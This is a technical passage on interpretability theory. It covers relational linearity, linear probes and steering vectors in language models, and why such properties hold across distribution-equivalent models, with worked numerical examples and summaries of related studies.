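The left side concerns the token right after the context, and the right side concerns the reply to the query. In the same example, if "Rome" has the unembedding (0, 1) and "Roma" has (0, −1), their difference is (0, 2), so the log-odds of "Rome" over "Roma" are 6 after the English text and −2 after the Italian one. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" were 4 and −4, which is 2 less in both cases, so the required equation holds with γ = u.

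This property also follows from relational linearity. If a model linearly represents q on Γ, and Γ_q lies within 𝓖, then it linearly represents the subspace Γ_q relative to q. The proof uses the definition of Γ_q as the image of A_qᵀP_Γ: any token difference in Γ_q can be written as A_qᵀγ for some γ in Γ, and therefore

(A_qᵀγ)·f(s) = γ·(A_q f(s)) = γ·(f(s⌢q) − a_q).

Under the diversity condition, 𝓖 is the whole space, so the requirement on Γ_q holds automatically. However, the conclusion can be vacuous, because the definition covers only token pairs whose difference lies exactly in Γ_q, which is at most a line for a yes-or-no query. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, but in a space with thousands of dimensions there is no reason to expect any of their differences to lie on a given line. If none does, the model has the property without any link between "Rome", "Roma"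 and the reply. Relational linearity therefore guarantees a probe, but not that the probe's direction matches a difference between words.

### Changing one reply and sparing the others

People who use steering vectors usually want to change one aspect of the output and leave the rest alone. Marconato and colleagues define a relational version of this. Suppose that a model linearly represents a query q₀ on Γ₀ and further queries q₁, …, q_m on Γ₁, …, Γ_m. It has *relational linear steering* for q₀ against the others if there is a vector v with

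P_Γ₀ A_q₀ v ≠ 0 and P_Γj A_qj v = 0 for j = 1, …, m.

Adding v to f(s) changes the formula's result for each query q by P_Γ A_q v, so only the reply to q₀ changes. In the example, adding (0, −4) to the English text's embedding (5, 3) gives (5, −1), the embedding of the Italian text.

Unlike the previous two properties, steering requires more than relational linearity, because the queries may depend on the same information. A vector v has no effect on a query exactly if it is perpendicular to that query's subspace Γ_q. So v must be perpendicular to each of Γ_q₁, …, Γ_qm but not to Γ_q₀. Being perpendicular to several subspaces is the same as being perpendicular to their *sum*, the set of all vectors obtained by adding one vector from each. A suitable v therefore exists if and only if Γ_q₀ is not contained in

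Γ_q₁ + … + Γ_qm.

We can find one by taking a vector w in Γ_q₀ that is not in the sum and subtracting its projection onto the sum. The remainder is perpendicular to all the other subspaces and has a positive inner product with w.

The published proposition uses the union of the other subspaces where it should use their sum. It requires only that some part of Γ_q₀ lie outside that union, which is too weak. Suppose one query is "Is the text written in English?" with Γ_q₁ = span(e₁), and another is "Is the text formal?" with Γ_q₂ = span(e₂). Let the log-odds for a third query, "Is the text written in formal English?", be the sum of the other two, so that Γ_q₀ = span(e₁ + e₂). The union of the first two subspaces is a pair of lines, and the third line meets them only at the origin, so the published condition holds. But if v is perpendicular to both e₁ and e₂, then v·(e₁ + e₂) = 0. Any vector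 that changes the third reply must therefore change at least one of the others, however many dimensions the model has.

The proof wrongly treats a vector outside a subspace as if it were perpendicular to it. This matters even when only one query's reply must stay unchanged. If that query has the subspace span(e₁), the proof allows v = e₁ + e₂, which would change the replies to both that query and the target query. Subtracting v's projection onto span(e₁) gives e₂, which changes only the reply to the target query.

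The corrected condition also limits how many replies one can control independently. Each yes-or-no query adds at most one dimension to the sum, so in a model with d dimensions, d queries with linearly independent weight vectors fill the whole space. Then no vector can change the reply to a further query without changing at least one of those d replies. The limit is much looser if small side effects are allowed. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension if each text has only a few of them and the readings can have small errors. They also find that, as with steering, the direction that adds a feature must be nearly perpendicular to the probe vectors of the other features but can be far from perpendicular to the directions that add those features.

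The definition is less relevant to intervention than its name suggests. It describes how the model would reply to the query in a different context whose embedding is f(s) + v. Adding v to f(s) changes the probabilities of the token right after s, but if we then append the query and run the model, the reply is the same as before. This is because a transformer passes the final-layer vector f(s) only to the output layer and doesn't use it in the computation for later tokens. Changing the reply by intervention requires editing an earlier layer.

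### Two earlier forms of relational linearity

The idea that relations act as matrices comes from Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, a report that preceded their 2001 journal article of the same title. Their data consist of triplets such as (4, +3, 7). Each concept gets a vector, each relation gets a matrix, and training adjusts both until the matrix for "+3" times the vector for 4 is closer to the vector for 7 than to any other. Minimising only the distance to the right answer would shrink all the vectors or matrices to zero, so training also has to push the product away from the wrong answers.

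In one experiment, the concepts were the numbers 0 to 9, and the relations were additions and subtractions of up to 4, with 9 followed by 0. After training on 70 of the 90 possible triplets, the system completed all 90 correctly using two-dimensional vectors. It had placed the numbers around a circle, and the matrices rotated one number to another. In the solution that Paccanaro and Hinton show, "+1" rotates by −108 degrees, rather than the 36 degrees that would put the numbers in counting order, and every sum is still correct. The relations are linear by design, and the system learns only the vectors and matrices.

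Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such matrices in trained language models, which aren't designed to contain them. For a sentence like "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", they took the middle-layer vector at the last token of the subject ("Miles Davis") and the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The network between these two points is a non-linear function. To approximate it, they took eight example subjects and computed the function's *Jacobian* for each, which is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. They averaged these matrices, and the matching constant terms, to get a single affine map for the relation. Because the averaged matrix underestimated how much the output changes, they also multiplied it by a factor greater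 than 1.

Any differentiable function is approximately linear close to a single point (*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, 2025), so such a map is informative only if it also works for new subjects. Hernandez and colleagues measured how often the map and the full model predict the same first token for the object, which they call faithfulness. Their dataset has 47 relations: 26 factual, 8 common sense, 6 linguistic and 7 involving social biases. They kept only the examples that the model got right, which for GPT-J included about half of the factual ones.

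For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on a majority of subjects. It did better than adding a constant vector to the subject's vector or using a linear regression fitted on the same number of examples. The map failed on other relations. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its predictions for more than 6% of them. Failures were most common when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly in one layer.

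They also tested whether the model uses this structure. To make GPT-J predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they used the inverse of the map to calculate the change in the subject's vector that would produce the output for a guitarist, made that change in the middle layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. Across relations, the success rate of these edits correlated with faithfulness at 0.84 and was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the rest of the network responds to the edited vector as the map predicts.

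The three versions of the idea differ in what they map and in how closely the result must match:

| | Input | Output | Required match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paccanaro and Hinton | Learned vector of a concept | Learned vector of the related concept | The right concept's vector is the closest |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Subject's vector in a middle layer | Final-layer vector before the object | Same most likely token, for a share of the tested subjects |
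| Marconato and colleagues | Final-layer vector of the context | Final-layer vector after the query, projected onto Γ | Exact equality, for every context |

The difference in layers matters most for the theory, because the theorem on equivalent models covers only final-layer vectors, and a map that is faithful in a middle layer may not be faithful in the last one. For the relation "plays the sport of", the maps were faithful when Hernandez and colleagues took the subject's vector from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but faithfulness fell sharply in later layers. It didn't fall when the prompt had the sport directly after the name, as in "LeBron James basketball". They suggest that the later layers replace information about the subject with information that helps to predict the next token. If so, relational linearity at the final layer is most plausible for queries whose answers also help to predict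 the next token. The language of a text is a good candidate, since an English text usually continues in English.

### Tests of the newer definition

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested the definition of relational probing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B short texts with questions about tense, truthfulness, language and subjectivity, and recorded the probabilities of the possible replies. They then fitted linear probes to predict these probabilities from the vectors of the texts alone. The set-up departs slightly from the definition, because the instructions come before the text and only a cue such as "Truthfulness:" comes after it. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's, which is zero if they are equal.

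For tense, the final-layer probe had an average divergence of about 0.02 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. If the model gives one of two replies a probability of 0.90, a probe that gives that reply 0.83 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that gives it 0.60 has a divergence of 0.23. So the replies about tense are close to linear in Llama and much less so in Gemma. The results for truthfulness were also largely linear, while those for language and subjectivity were weaker or depended on the model. Results for surface features were best in early layers, and those for more abstract features were best in the middle layers.

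Relational linearity concerns a model's replies, whether or not they are correct. Llama was poor at distinguishing subjective from objective statements, but a linear probe on its middle layers could still approximately predict its wrong answers. Valer and colleagues also computed a score that flags queries to which a model gives nearly the same reply for every text, since a probe can match those replies without using any information from the text.

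Valer and colleagues also asked about truthfulness once with the replies "Yes" and "No" and once with "True" and "False", and found that rewording a query affected the probes to varying degrees. Marconato and colleagues call one query a *paraphrase* of another for a given model if the log-odds of its replies are always a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other's. Under mild conditions, an invertible linear map then connects the relevant parts of f(s⌢q₁) and f(s⌢q₂), so the model linearly represents both queries or neither. The uneven results suggest that some rewordings that people would consider paraphrases are not paraphrases for the models in this strict sense.

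Other follow-ups have asked why some relations are more linear than others. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that maps of the type Hernandez and colleagues used agreed with the model on 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then built a linear map that involves no particular relation, using the prompt "… is known for" with other subjects of the same type, and checked how highly it ranked the model's eventual answer. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linearity depends largely on how prominent a fact already is in the subject's vector. (How often subject and object occur together in the training text also plays a part.)

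Their analysis also shows why a high faithfulness score can be misleading. The relation between first names and gender scores far better than the prominence of the answer would predict, probably because there are only two possible answers. For people's universities, the first token of the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, so a map that always outputs this token would be right more than half the time. Such shortcuts are harder to use under the definition of Marconato and colleagues, which requires an exact match of the reply probabilities, unless the model's replies barely vary.

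An affine map also gives an output for every input, even when the model knows nothing about the subject. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on invented people, places and companies, using 200 prompts for each of 15 relations. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, one response placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States. Lu and colleagues suspect that the linear map makes a plausible answer easy to produce, but they measured only a correlation.

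### Information that is present and information that is readable

When a linear probe fails to find some information, the network has almost never literally discarded it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a standard transformer language model, different prompts practically always lead to different final vectors at the last token, so one could in principle recover the whole prompt from f(s).

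The proof treats the vectors as functions of the network's parameters. If the activation functions are sufficiently smooth (*real-analytic*), so is the squared distance between f(s) and f(s′) for any two different prompts s and s′. A real-analytic function is either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that separate the two prompts. A random initialisation therefore has probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector. They then show that a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so the result holds after any finite number of training steps.

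The theorem has exceptions, such as when two tokens have identical input vectors, and it doesn't cover parameters rounded to a few bits. The team also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest final-layer vectors were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth.

If f(s) determines s, as in the theorem, then it also determines s⌢q and therefore f(s⌢q). So for every query q, some function maps f(s) to f(s⌢q), even in an untrained network. Relational linearity adds only the claim that this function is affine on the subspace Γ.

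A simple function of the embedding may not be linear. Suppose that the first coordinate of f(s) is 1 for English texts and −1 for others, and that the second is 1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones. To answer the query "Is the text either formal English or informal and in another language?", a linear probe would need a positive score w·f(s) + b at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). These two scores add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The probe would also need negative scores at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative. No linear probe can therefore answer the query, although the product of the two coordinates does. The linear probes for black and white discs in the Othello network failed for a similar reason.

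Linear probes also need more dimensions than non-linear decoders to recover features. Garg and colleagues studied networks that represent each text as a sum of feature directions, with at most k of m possible features present. A non-linear decoder can recover the features from a vector with on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, while linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). So a network can represent a text as a linear sum of features that a linear probe cannot separate.

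Information can be linearly readable without determining the output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence a third time. The model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's affine map to the vector for the subject's last mention, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

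## Properties held by all equivalent models or by none

Relational linearity is a property of vectors, and two models can make identical predictions with different vectors. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, if one model has relational linearity, every distribution-equivalent model has it too. The conditions restrict the property to the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions. Under the same conditions, one can restate relational linearity in terms of probabilities alone, which makes the result almost obvious because distribution-equivalent models assign the same probabilities.

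### The theorem

Take two distribution-equivalent models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), and the matrices S and T that connect their effective subspaces. Suppose that the first model linearly represents a query q on a subspace Γ, with the matrix A_q and the constant a_q, and that

Γ ⊆ 𝓝 and Γ_q ⊆ 𝓜.

Then the second model linearly represents q on Γ′ = TΓ, the set of all vectors Tγ with γ in Γ. This subspace lies in 𝓝′.

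Γ contains the directions that distinguish the replies after the query, and Γ_q contains the directions of f(s) from which the formula predicts them. We can require Γ to lie in 𝓝 because replacing Γ by its projection onto 𝓝 loses no information about the replies. Every direction in 𝓖 has the same inner product with each embedding as its projection onto 𝓝 has. If the direction is perpendicular to 𝓝, its inner product with f(s⌢q) is always zero, which is trivial to predict.

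The requirement on Γ_q matters much more. Equivalent models can differ arbitrarily in the part of f(s) perpendicular to 𝓜, so if a formula relies on this part in one model, the same part may be only noise in another. If a model satisfies the diversity condition, 𝓜 and 𝓝 are the whole space, and both requirements hold.

### Carrying the matrix from one model to the other

The published proof manipulates projectors and pseudo-inverses of whole matrices. It is easier to follow one vector γ in Γ at a time. Relational linearity on Γ means that, for every such γ and every context s,

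γ·f(s⌢q) = (A_qᵀγ)·f(s) + γ·a_q.

We want the same kind of equation for the second model, with γ′ = Tγ in place of γ.

Start with the left side. Since γ′ lies in 𝓝′, its inner product with f′(s⌢q) depends only on the projection of f′(s⌢q) onto 𝓜′, which is S P_𝓜 f(s⌢q). Therefore

γ′·f′(s⌢q) = (Tγ)·(S P_𝓜 f(s⌢q)) = γᵀ TᵀS P_𝓜 f(s⌢q) = γ·f(s⌢q).

The last step uses TᵀS = P_𝓝 P_𝓜, the transpose of the condition that links S and T. So the left side has the same value in both models.

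The right side needs the requirement on Γ_q. The vector A_qᵀγ lies in Γ_q and therefore in 𝓜, so its inner product with f(s) depends only on P_𝓜 f(s). The pseudo-inverse S⁺ recovers this projection from the second model, because S⁺f′(s) = P_𝓜 f(s). This gives

(A_qᵀγ)·f(s) = (A_qᵀγ)·(S⁺f′(s)) = γ·(A_q S⁺ f′(s)).

Finally, γ = T⁺γ′. Substituting this everywhere on the right produces

γ′·f′(s⌢q) = γ′·(A′_q f′(s) + a′_q), where A′_q = (T⁺)ᵀ A_q S⁺ and a′_q = (T⁺)ᵀ a_q.

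This holds for every γ′ in Γ′, so the second model linearly represents the query on Γ′. Its Γ′_q is (S⁺)ᵀΓ_q, which lies in 𝓜′, so the second model also meets both requirements. The same argument works with the two models swapped. Among equivalent models, therefore, either all have the property in this restricted sense or none does.

If two models have equal width and satisfy the diversity condition, T is the inverse transpose of S, and the formulas simplify to A′_q = S A_q S⁻¹ and a′_q = S a_q. These are the usual change-of-basis formulas from linear algebra.

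We can check this on the earlier two-dimensional model. In that model, the first coordinate after the query "Is the text written in English?" was 1 less than the second coordinate before the query, and the log-odds of "yes" over "no" were twice that first coordinate. Let S send each embedding (a, b) to (a, a + b). Then both rows of A′_q are (−1, 1), and a′_q = (−1, −1). The English text's embedding changes from (5, 3) to (5, 8), and the new formula gives a first coordinate of 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 after the query. T leaves the difference between "yes" and "no" at (2, 0), so the log-odds are still 4.

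### What carries over to probes and subspaces

Suppose that w·f(s) + b gives the log-odds of "yes" over "no" after the query, and that w lies in 𝓜. In the second model, the weights (S⁺)ᵀw and the same constant b give each context the same score as in the first model, so the two probes make the same mistakes.

This argument applies however the probe was obtained. A probe that predicts human labels from final-layer vectors has an exact counterpart in every equivalent model, provided its weight vector lies in 𝓜. Steering vectors also carry over. If every query involved meets the two requirements, and v changes one reply and leaves the others unchanged, then Sv does the same in the second model.

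Valer and colleagues extended relational probing to all layers, but the guarantee fails at the earlier ones. The probe has to predict reply probabilities from a layer's vectors. Those probabilities still depend only on the distribution, but the distribution doesn't determine the earlier-layer vectors.

For subspaces spanned by token differences, Marconato and colleagues derive the conclusion from their proposition that relational linearity implies a linear subspace. That proposition requires Γ_q to lie in 𝓖, but the theorem only places Γ_q in 𝓜, which is contained in 𝓕 and not necessarily in 𝓖. The proposition therefore may not apply unless diversity holds.

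Without diversity, the equation for a particular token pair still holds in every equivalent model if it holds in one, because equivalent models have the same log-odds. If the log-odds of "Rome" over "Roma" match the reply to the query in one model, they match it in all of them. But the difference between the two unembeddings can lie outside the subspace in some of these models. For example, a second model might give each unembedding an extra coordinate in which every embedding is zero. The unembeddings could take any values in this coordinate without affecting predictions, so the difference between "Rome" and "Roma" would usually have a nonzero component along it.

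### The theorem without vectors

Marconato and colleagues state their result in terms of vectors, but their definitions also lead to a version that doesn't use vectors. The log-odds of token y over the pivot y₀ are ℓ_y(s) = f(s)·g₀(y).

Every γ in Γ is a weighted sum of the vectors g₀(y), because Γ lies in 𝓖. So after the query, γ·f(s⌢q) is the weighted sum of the log-odds ℓ_y(s⌢q) with the same weights. For a yes-or-no query, we can take the log-odds of "yes" over "no".

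Now consider the context before the query. The vector w = A_qᵀγ lies in 𝓜, which is the projection of 𝓖 onto 𝓕. Hence w = P_𝓕 v for some v in 𝓖, and w·f(s) = v·f(s), since f(s) already lies in 𝓕. But v is also a weighted sum of the vectors g₀(y), say with weights b_y, so w·f(s) is a weighted sum of the log-odds before the query. Putting the two together, there are weights b_y and a constant c such that, for every context s,

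log [p("yes" | s⌢q) / p("no" | s⌢q)] = c + Σ_y b_y log [p(y | s) / p(y₀ | s)].

The steps also work in reverse, so if the equation holds, then in any model with this distribution, the vector P_𝓕 Σ_y b_y g₀(y) lies in 𝓜 and is the weight vector of an exact probe. With more than two replies, there is one such equation for each independent difference between replies.

Under the two requirements, relational linearity means that the log-odds of the replies are an affine function of the log-odds of the next token before the query. This equation does not contain f or g, so whether it holds depends only on the distribution. Equivalent models have the same distribution, so either all of them have the property or none does. The matrices S and T are needed only to find the corresponding directions in each model.

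In the example with "Rome" and "Roma", the log-odds of "yes" over "no" were always 2 less than those of "Rome" over "Roma", so the odds were e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as large. Testing this requires only the model's output probabilities, not its internal vectors.

The same reasoning gives a condition under which every query is linear. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a larger table than L, with a row for each context s and a column for each pair of a continuation q and a next token y. Each entry is the logit of y after s⌢q, shifted so that the logits average zero. The columns with an empty continuation have rank k, the effective complexity. If the whole table also has rank k, every other column is a weighted sum of those with an empty continuation, and the model linearly represents every query.

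Golowich and colleagues had shown in an earlier paper, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, that a simple recurrent model can produce a distribution if and only if its table has rank at most d for contexts of each length. This model keeps a state of d numbers, computes the next-token probabilities from it with a matrix and a softmax, and multiplies the state by a matrix for each token it reads. A query of ten tokens is then a product of ten matrices. This is close to Paccanaro and Hinton's idea that relations act as matrices, but applied to every string of text.

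### Three cases on four contexts

A small example shows how the property can hold in all models, fail in all of them, or seem to hold in only some. The example has four contexts, each with a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). The first number is the log-odds of "Rome" over "Roma" after the context, which is 1 if the context is in English and −1 if it is in Italian. The second is the log-odds of another pair of tokens, which is 1 if the context ends with an instruction to answer the next question honestly and −1 if it ends with an instruction to lie.

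The query is again "Is the text written in English?" The instruction has no effect on one model, which leans towards "no", so its log-odds of "yes" over "no" are 2x₁ − 1. Another model follows the instruction, and its log-odds are 4x₁x₂. The two models have different distributions, so they belong to different classes of equivalent models. Each percentage is the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no".

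| x₁ | x₂ | 2x₁ − 1 | Share of "yes" | 4x₁x₂ | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 73% | −4 | 2% |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | 5% | −4 | 2% |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 5% | 4 | 98% |

**The instruction has no effect.** The log-odds 2x₁ − 1 are an affine function of x₁, so every equivalent model represents the query linearly. If the embedding is (x₁, x₂), the probe has weights (2, 0) and constant −1. If an equivalent model has the embedding (x₁ + x₂, x₂), the weights (2, −2) with the same constant give the same result, because 2(x₁ + x₂) − 2x₂ − 1 = 2x₁ − 1.

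**The model obeys the instruction.** No affine function equals 4x₁x₂ on all four contexts, for the same reason that no linear probe worked for the earlier query about formal English. The points (x₁, x₂) are the corners of a square. An affine function has the same sum over each pair of opposite corners, but 4x₁x₂ sums to 8 over one pair and −8 over the other. So no equivalent model can represent the query linearly with Γ_q inside 𝓜.

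The best linear probe on (x₁, x₂) does no better than guessing. It assigns 50% to each reply in every context, although the model always assigns 98% to one of them. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's reply probabilities and the probe's is 0.60, while an exact match would give 0.

We can add a third coordinate to the embedding, so that f(s) = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), and set that coordinate to zero in every unembedding. This changes no probabilities, and the log-odds of the replies are still 4x₁x₂, but a probe with weights (0, 0, 4) now reproduces them exactly. The new model therefore satisfies the definition of relational linearity, although the equivalent two-dimensional model doesn't.

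The theorem still holds because Γ_q is the line along the third axis, while 𝓜 is the plane spanned by the first two. Another equivalent model could fill the third coordinate with zeros or random numbers, and the probe would fail again. Marconato and colleagues make the same point with squares instead of products. If Γ_q lies outside 𝓜, an equivalent model can square the relevant coordinates, which destroys the linear relationship.

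This construction works for any query, because we can always append to every embedding a coordinate that holds the log-odds of "yes" after s⌢q, and append a zero to every unembedding. Without the requirement on Γ_q, at least one equivalent model would therefore represent each query linearly, and the "none" case would never occur.

A_q is not always unique. Suppose that the third coordinate is always 1 and that the reply log-odds are 2x₁ − 1. The −1 can come from the third coordinate, with weights (2, 0, −1), or from the constant a_q, with weights (2, 0, 0). Only the second choice satisfies the requirement, but one suitable choice is enough for the theorem. The version in terms of log-odds avoids the ambiguity.

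A coordinate along which the unembeddings barely vary is harder to handle. Suppose the unembeddings of two further tokens differ by (0, 0, 0.01), so that their log-odds after s are 0.01·x₁x₂. The third coordinate now affects the predictions, so it belongs to 𝓜. The log-odds of "yes" are 400 times those of the new pair, and every equivalent model represents the query linearly.

But no linear probe can answer the query in a model that drops the third coordinate, even though its predictions after these four contexts are almost the same. The only difference is that it gives the two new tokens equal probability, while the original splits their combined probability 50.25 to 49.75. So a property can hold in every exactly equivalent model and be absent from a nearly equivalent one. This is a linear-probe version of the problem that Nielsen and colleagues found for embeddings in general. A weight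 as large as 400 in the log-odds equation is a sign that a property is fragile in this way. Such cases could occur in GPT-2 Small, where about a dozen directions barely affect the output.

### Reworded queries and constant replies

Two queries are paraphrases if their reply log-odds are fixed multiples of each other. This depends only on the distribution, so two queries are paraphrases in every equivalent model or in none. The multiple can be negative, so "Is the text written in English?" and "Is the text written in another language?" count as paraphrases if their log-odds of "yes" over "no" are exact negatives of each other.

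This definition is stricter than necessary to ensure that if one query is linear, the other is too, because it doesn't allow an added constant. Suppose one wording gives reply log-odds of 2x₁ − 1 and another gives x₁ + 3, perhaps because the new wording makes "yes" more likely. At x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, the first gives 1 and −3 and the second gives 4 and 2, so neither is a multiple of the other. Yet both are affine functions of x₁, and both queries are linear. A rewording breaks linearity only if its effect depends on the context in a more complicated way. For example, a second wording might make the model follow the instruction to lie, which would change the log-odds from 2x₁ − 1 to 4x₁x₂.

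The other extreme is a query like "Whatever follows reply with 42". If the replies never change, A_q can be zero and a_q can be f(q), the embedding of the query alone. Γ_q then contains only the zero vector, which lies in every 𝓜. The property therefore holds in all equivalent models, but it gives no information about how they represent the context.

Exactly constant replies are probably rare, because the definition covers every context. For example, a model that follows instructions would not reply with 42 to the context "Disregard the next sentence and write a poem".

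### Every string, including nonsense

The same difficulty arises for ordinary queries and is why the model that obeys the instruction to lie fails. On the two contexts that ask for honesty, x₂ = 1 and the model's log-odds are 4x₁. If texts that ask for a lie are rare, a researcher who samples ordinary text might never notice the failure.

Leaving out any one context can make a nonlinear property look linear. Without the Italian text that asks for a lie, the function 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 fits the other three contexts perfectly, with values of 4, −4 and −4. On the missing context, it gives −12 instead of 4. An affine function of k log-odds has k + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can fit any replies on k + 1 contexts in general position. For a model with an effective complexity of 4,096, a perfect fit on 4,000 texts would therefore be no evidence of linearity. The probe has to succeed on texts that were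 not used to fit it.

One can relax the definition by requiring the equation only for a chosen set of contexts, such as English news articles. Valer and colleagues similarly required an exact match on multiple contexts rather than on every string. The all-or-none result still holds if 𝓕 is defined using only the chosen contexts and those same contexts followed by q. It then applies to all models that make the same predictions on these strings, however much they differ elsewhere. However, the property then depends on both the model and the set of contexts, so a query can be linear for news articles but not for chat transcripts.

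*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* included nonsense strings in its experiments on OLMo-1b, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. If a weighted sum of the logits after several contexts is close to zero for ordinary continuations, it also tends to be close to zero when the continuations are scrambled tokens. The linear relationships between contexts that hold for ordinary continuations overlap with those that hold for nonsense far more than chance would predict.

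Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing relational linearity. The team approximated the logits after each of 50 Wikipedia passages by a weighted sum of the logits after other contexts. If the model linearly represented every continuation, weights that add up to one and match the logits right after the passage would also match them after the same continuation was added to the passage and to the other contexts.

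Weights fitted only to the next-token logits predicted the first new token well but later tokens significantly worse, while weights fitted to longer continuations did better. This is evidence that next-token log-odds do not linearly determine everything a model will go on to predict. However, small errors in the first fit could have contributed to the result, and the experiment covers continuations in general, so particular questions might still be linear.

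Golowich and colleagues handle exceptional strings by asking for a low-rank table that is close to the real one on average, over contexts and continuations drawn mostly from the model's own output, so rare strings hardly count. They tested this on OLMo2-1b with 4,000 contexts and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The error hardly changed when they used a half or a quarter of the table, which suggests it would also stay low on the full table. However, the error fell slowly as the rank increased, roughly in proportion to the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take a rank about 1,000 times as large if the trend continued.

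Averaging also extends the theorem from whether a property holds to how closely it holds. For a given query and distribution over contexts, the smallest average divergence that any linear probe with weights in 𝓜 can achieve is the same for all equivalent models, because they have matching probes with identical scores. This minimum is 0 for the model that ignores the instruction to lie and 0.60 for the one that obeys it, whatever vectors they use. Researchers often penalise large weights when they fit a probe, and the size of the weights depends on the choice of vectors. Equivalent models can therefore produce different probing results even though the best possible probe is equally good in each.

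## Parallel directions, angles and distances

The best-known linear property is parallelism between differences of word vectors, such as the difference between "king" and "queen" or, in the opening example of Marconato and colleagues, "easy" and "easiest". This property involves no query. If two models are equivalent, the same differences are parallel within 𝓝 in both. Researchers compare angles and lengths far more often, but these generally differ between equivalent models.

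### Parallel differences and proportional log-odds

Let δ₁ = g("easiest") − g("easy") and δ₂ = g("luckiest") − g("lucky"). The two differences are *parallel in 𝓝* if P_𝓝 δ₁ = β P_𝓝 δ₂ for some non-zero number β. Marconato and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if, for every context s,

log [p("easiest" | s) / p("easy" | s)] = β log [p("luckiest" | s) / p("lucky" | s)].

The left side is δ₁·f(s) and the right side is βδ₂·f(s), so the equation means that δ₁ − βδ₂ is perpendicular to every embedding. This vector lies in 𝓖, and the vectors in 𝓖 that are perpendicular to every embedding are exactly those that P_𝓝 sends to zero.

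Since the equation contains only probabilities, it holds in all equivalent models or in none. So if two differences are parallel in 𝓝, the corresponding differences in an equivalent model are parallel in 𝓝′, with the same β. The same reasoning applies to contexts. Two differences between embeddings are parallel in 𝓜 if and only if one change of context shifts every token's log-odds over the pivot β times as much as the other does.

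Outside 𝓝, parallelism can disappear. Suppose that every embedding has a zero in its second coordinate. One model might have δ₁ = (2, 0) and δ₂ = (1, 0), and an equivalent model might have δ₁ = (2, −1) and δ₂ = (1, 3). In both models, the first pair's log-odds are always twice the second pair's, but in the second model the angle between the differences is 98 degrees. Under the diversity condition this can't happen. (Plots of the full vectors often show parallel differences too, which the theorem alone does not guarantee.)

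Requiring a single β for every context is demanding, because the odds for one pair of words must always be the same fixed power of the odds for the other. If "easiest" is 9 times as likely as "easy" in a context where "luckiest" is 3 times as likely as "lucky", then β = 2. In any context where "lucky" is 10 times as likely as "luckiest", "easy" must then be 100 times as likely as "easiest".

Common phrases can break this rule. After "Of all of them, this one was the", a good model should give both superlatives a higher probability than their base adjectives, so β must be positive. After "They were among the", it may well give "lucky" a higher probability than "luckiest", because "among the lucky few" is a common phrase, but still give "easiest" a higher probability than "easy". One of the log-odds is then positive and the other negative, so β would have to be negative. The rule also fails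 if the two log-odds vary but always differ by the same nonzero constant, because they are then not proportional.

We should therefore expect real differences to be only approximately parallel. If δ₁ = βδ₂ + r, then δ₁·f(s) and βδ₂·f(s) differ by r·f(s), which can be small in most contexts and large after a phrase like "They were among the". This fits the similar but noisy directions that Park and colleagues found for word pairs in LLaMA-2-7B, including comparatives and superlatives.

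### Angles and lengths

An invertible matrix can change the angle between two unembeddings, as the example with "yes" and "no" showed, but it keeps parallel lines parallel. In the next example, four words differ in gender and in language, and the second model's unembeddings are the first model's multiplied by the matrix T with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1).

| | "king" | "queen" | "roi" | "reine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
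| First model | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Second model | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (4, 0) |

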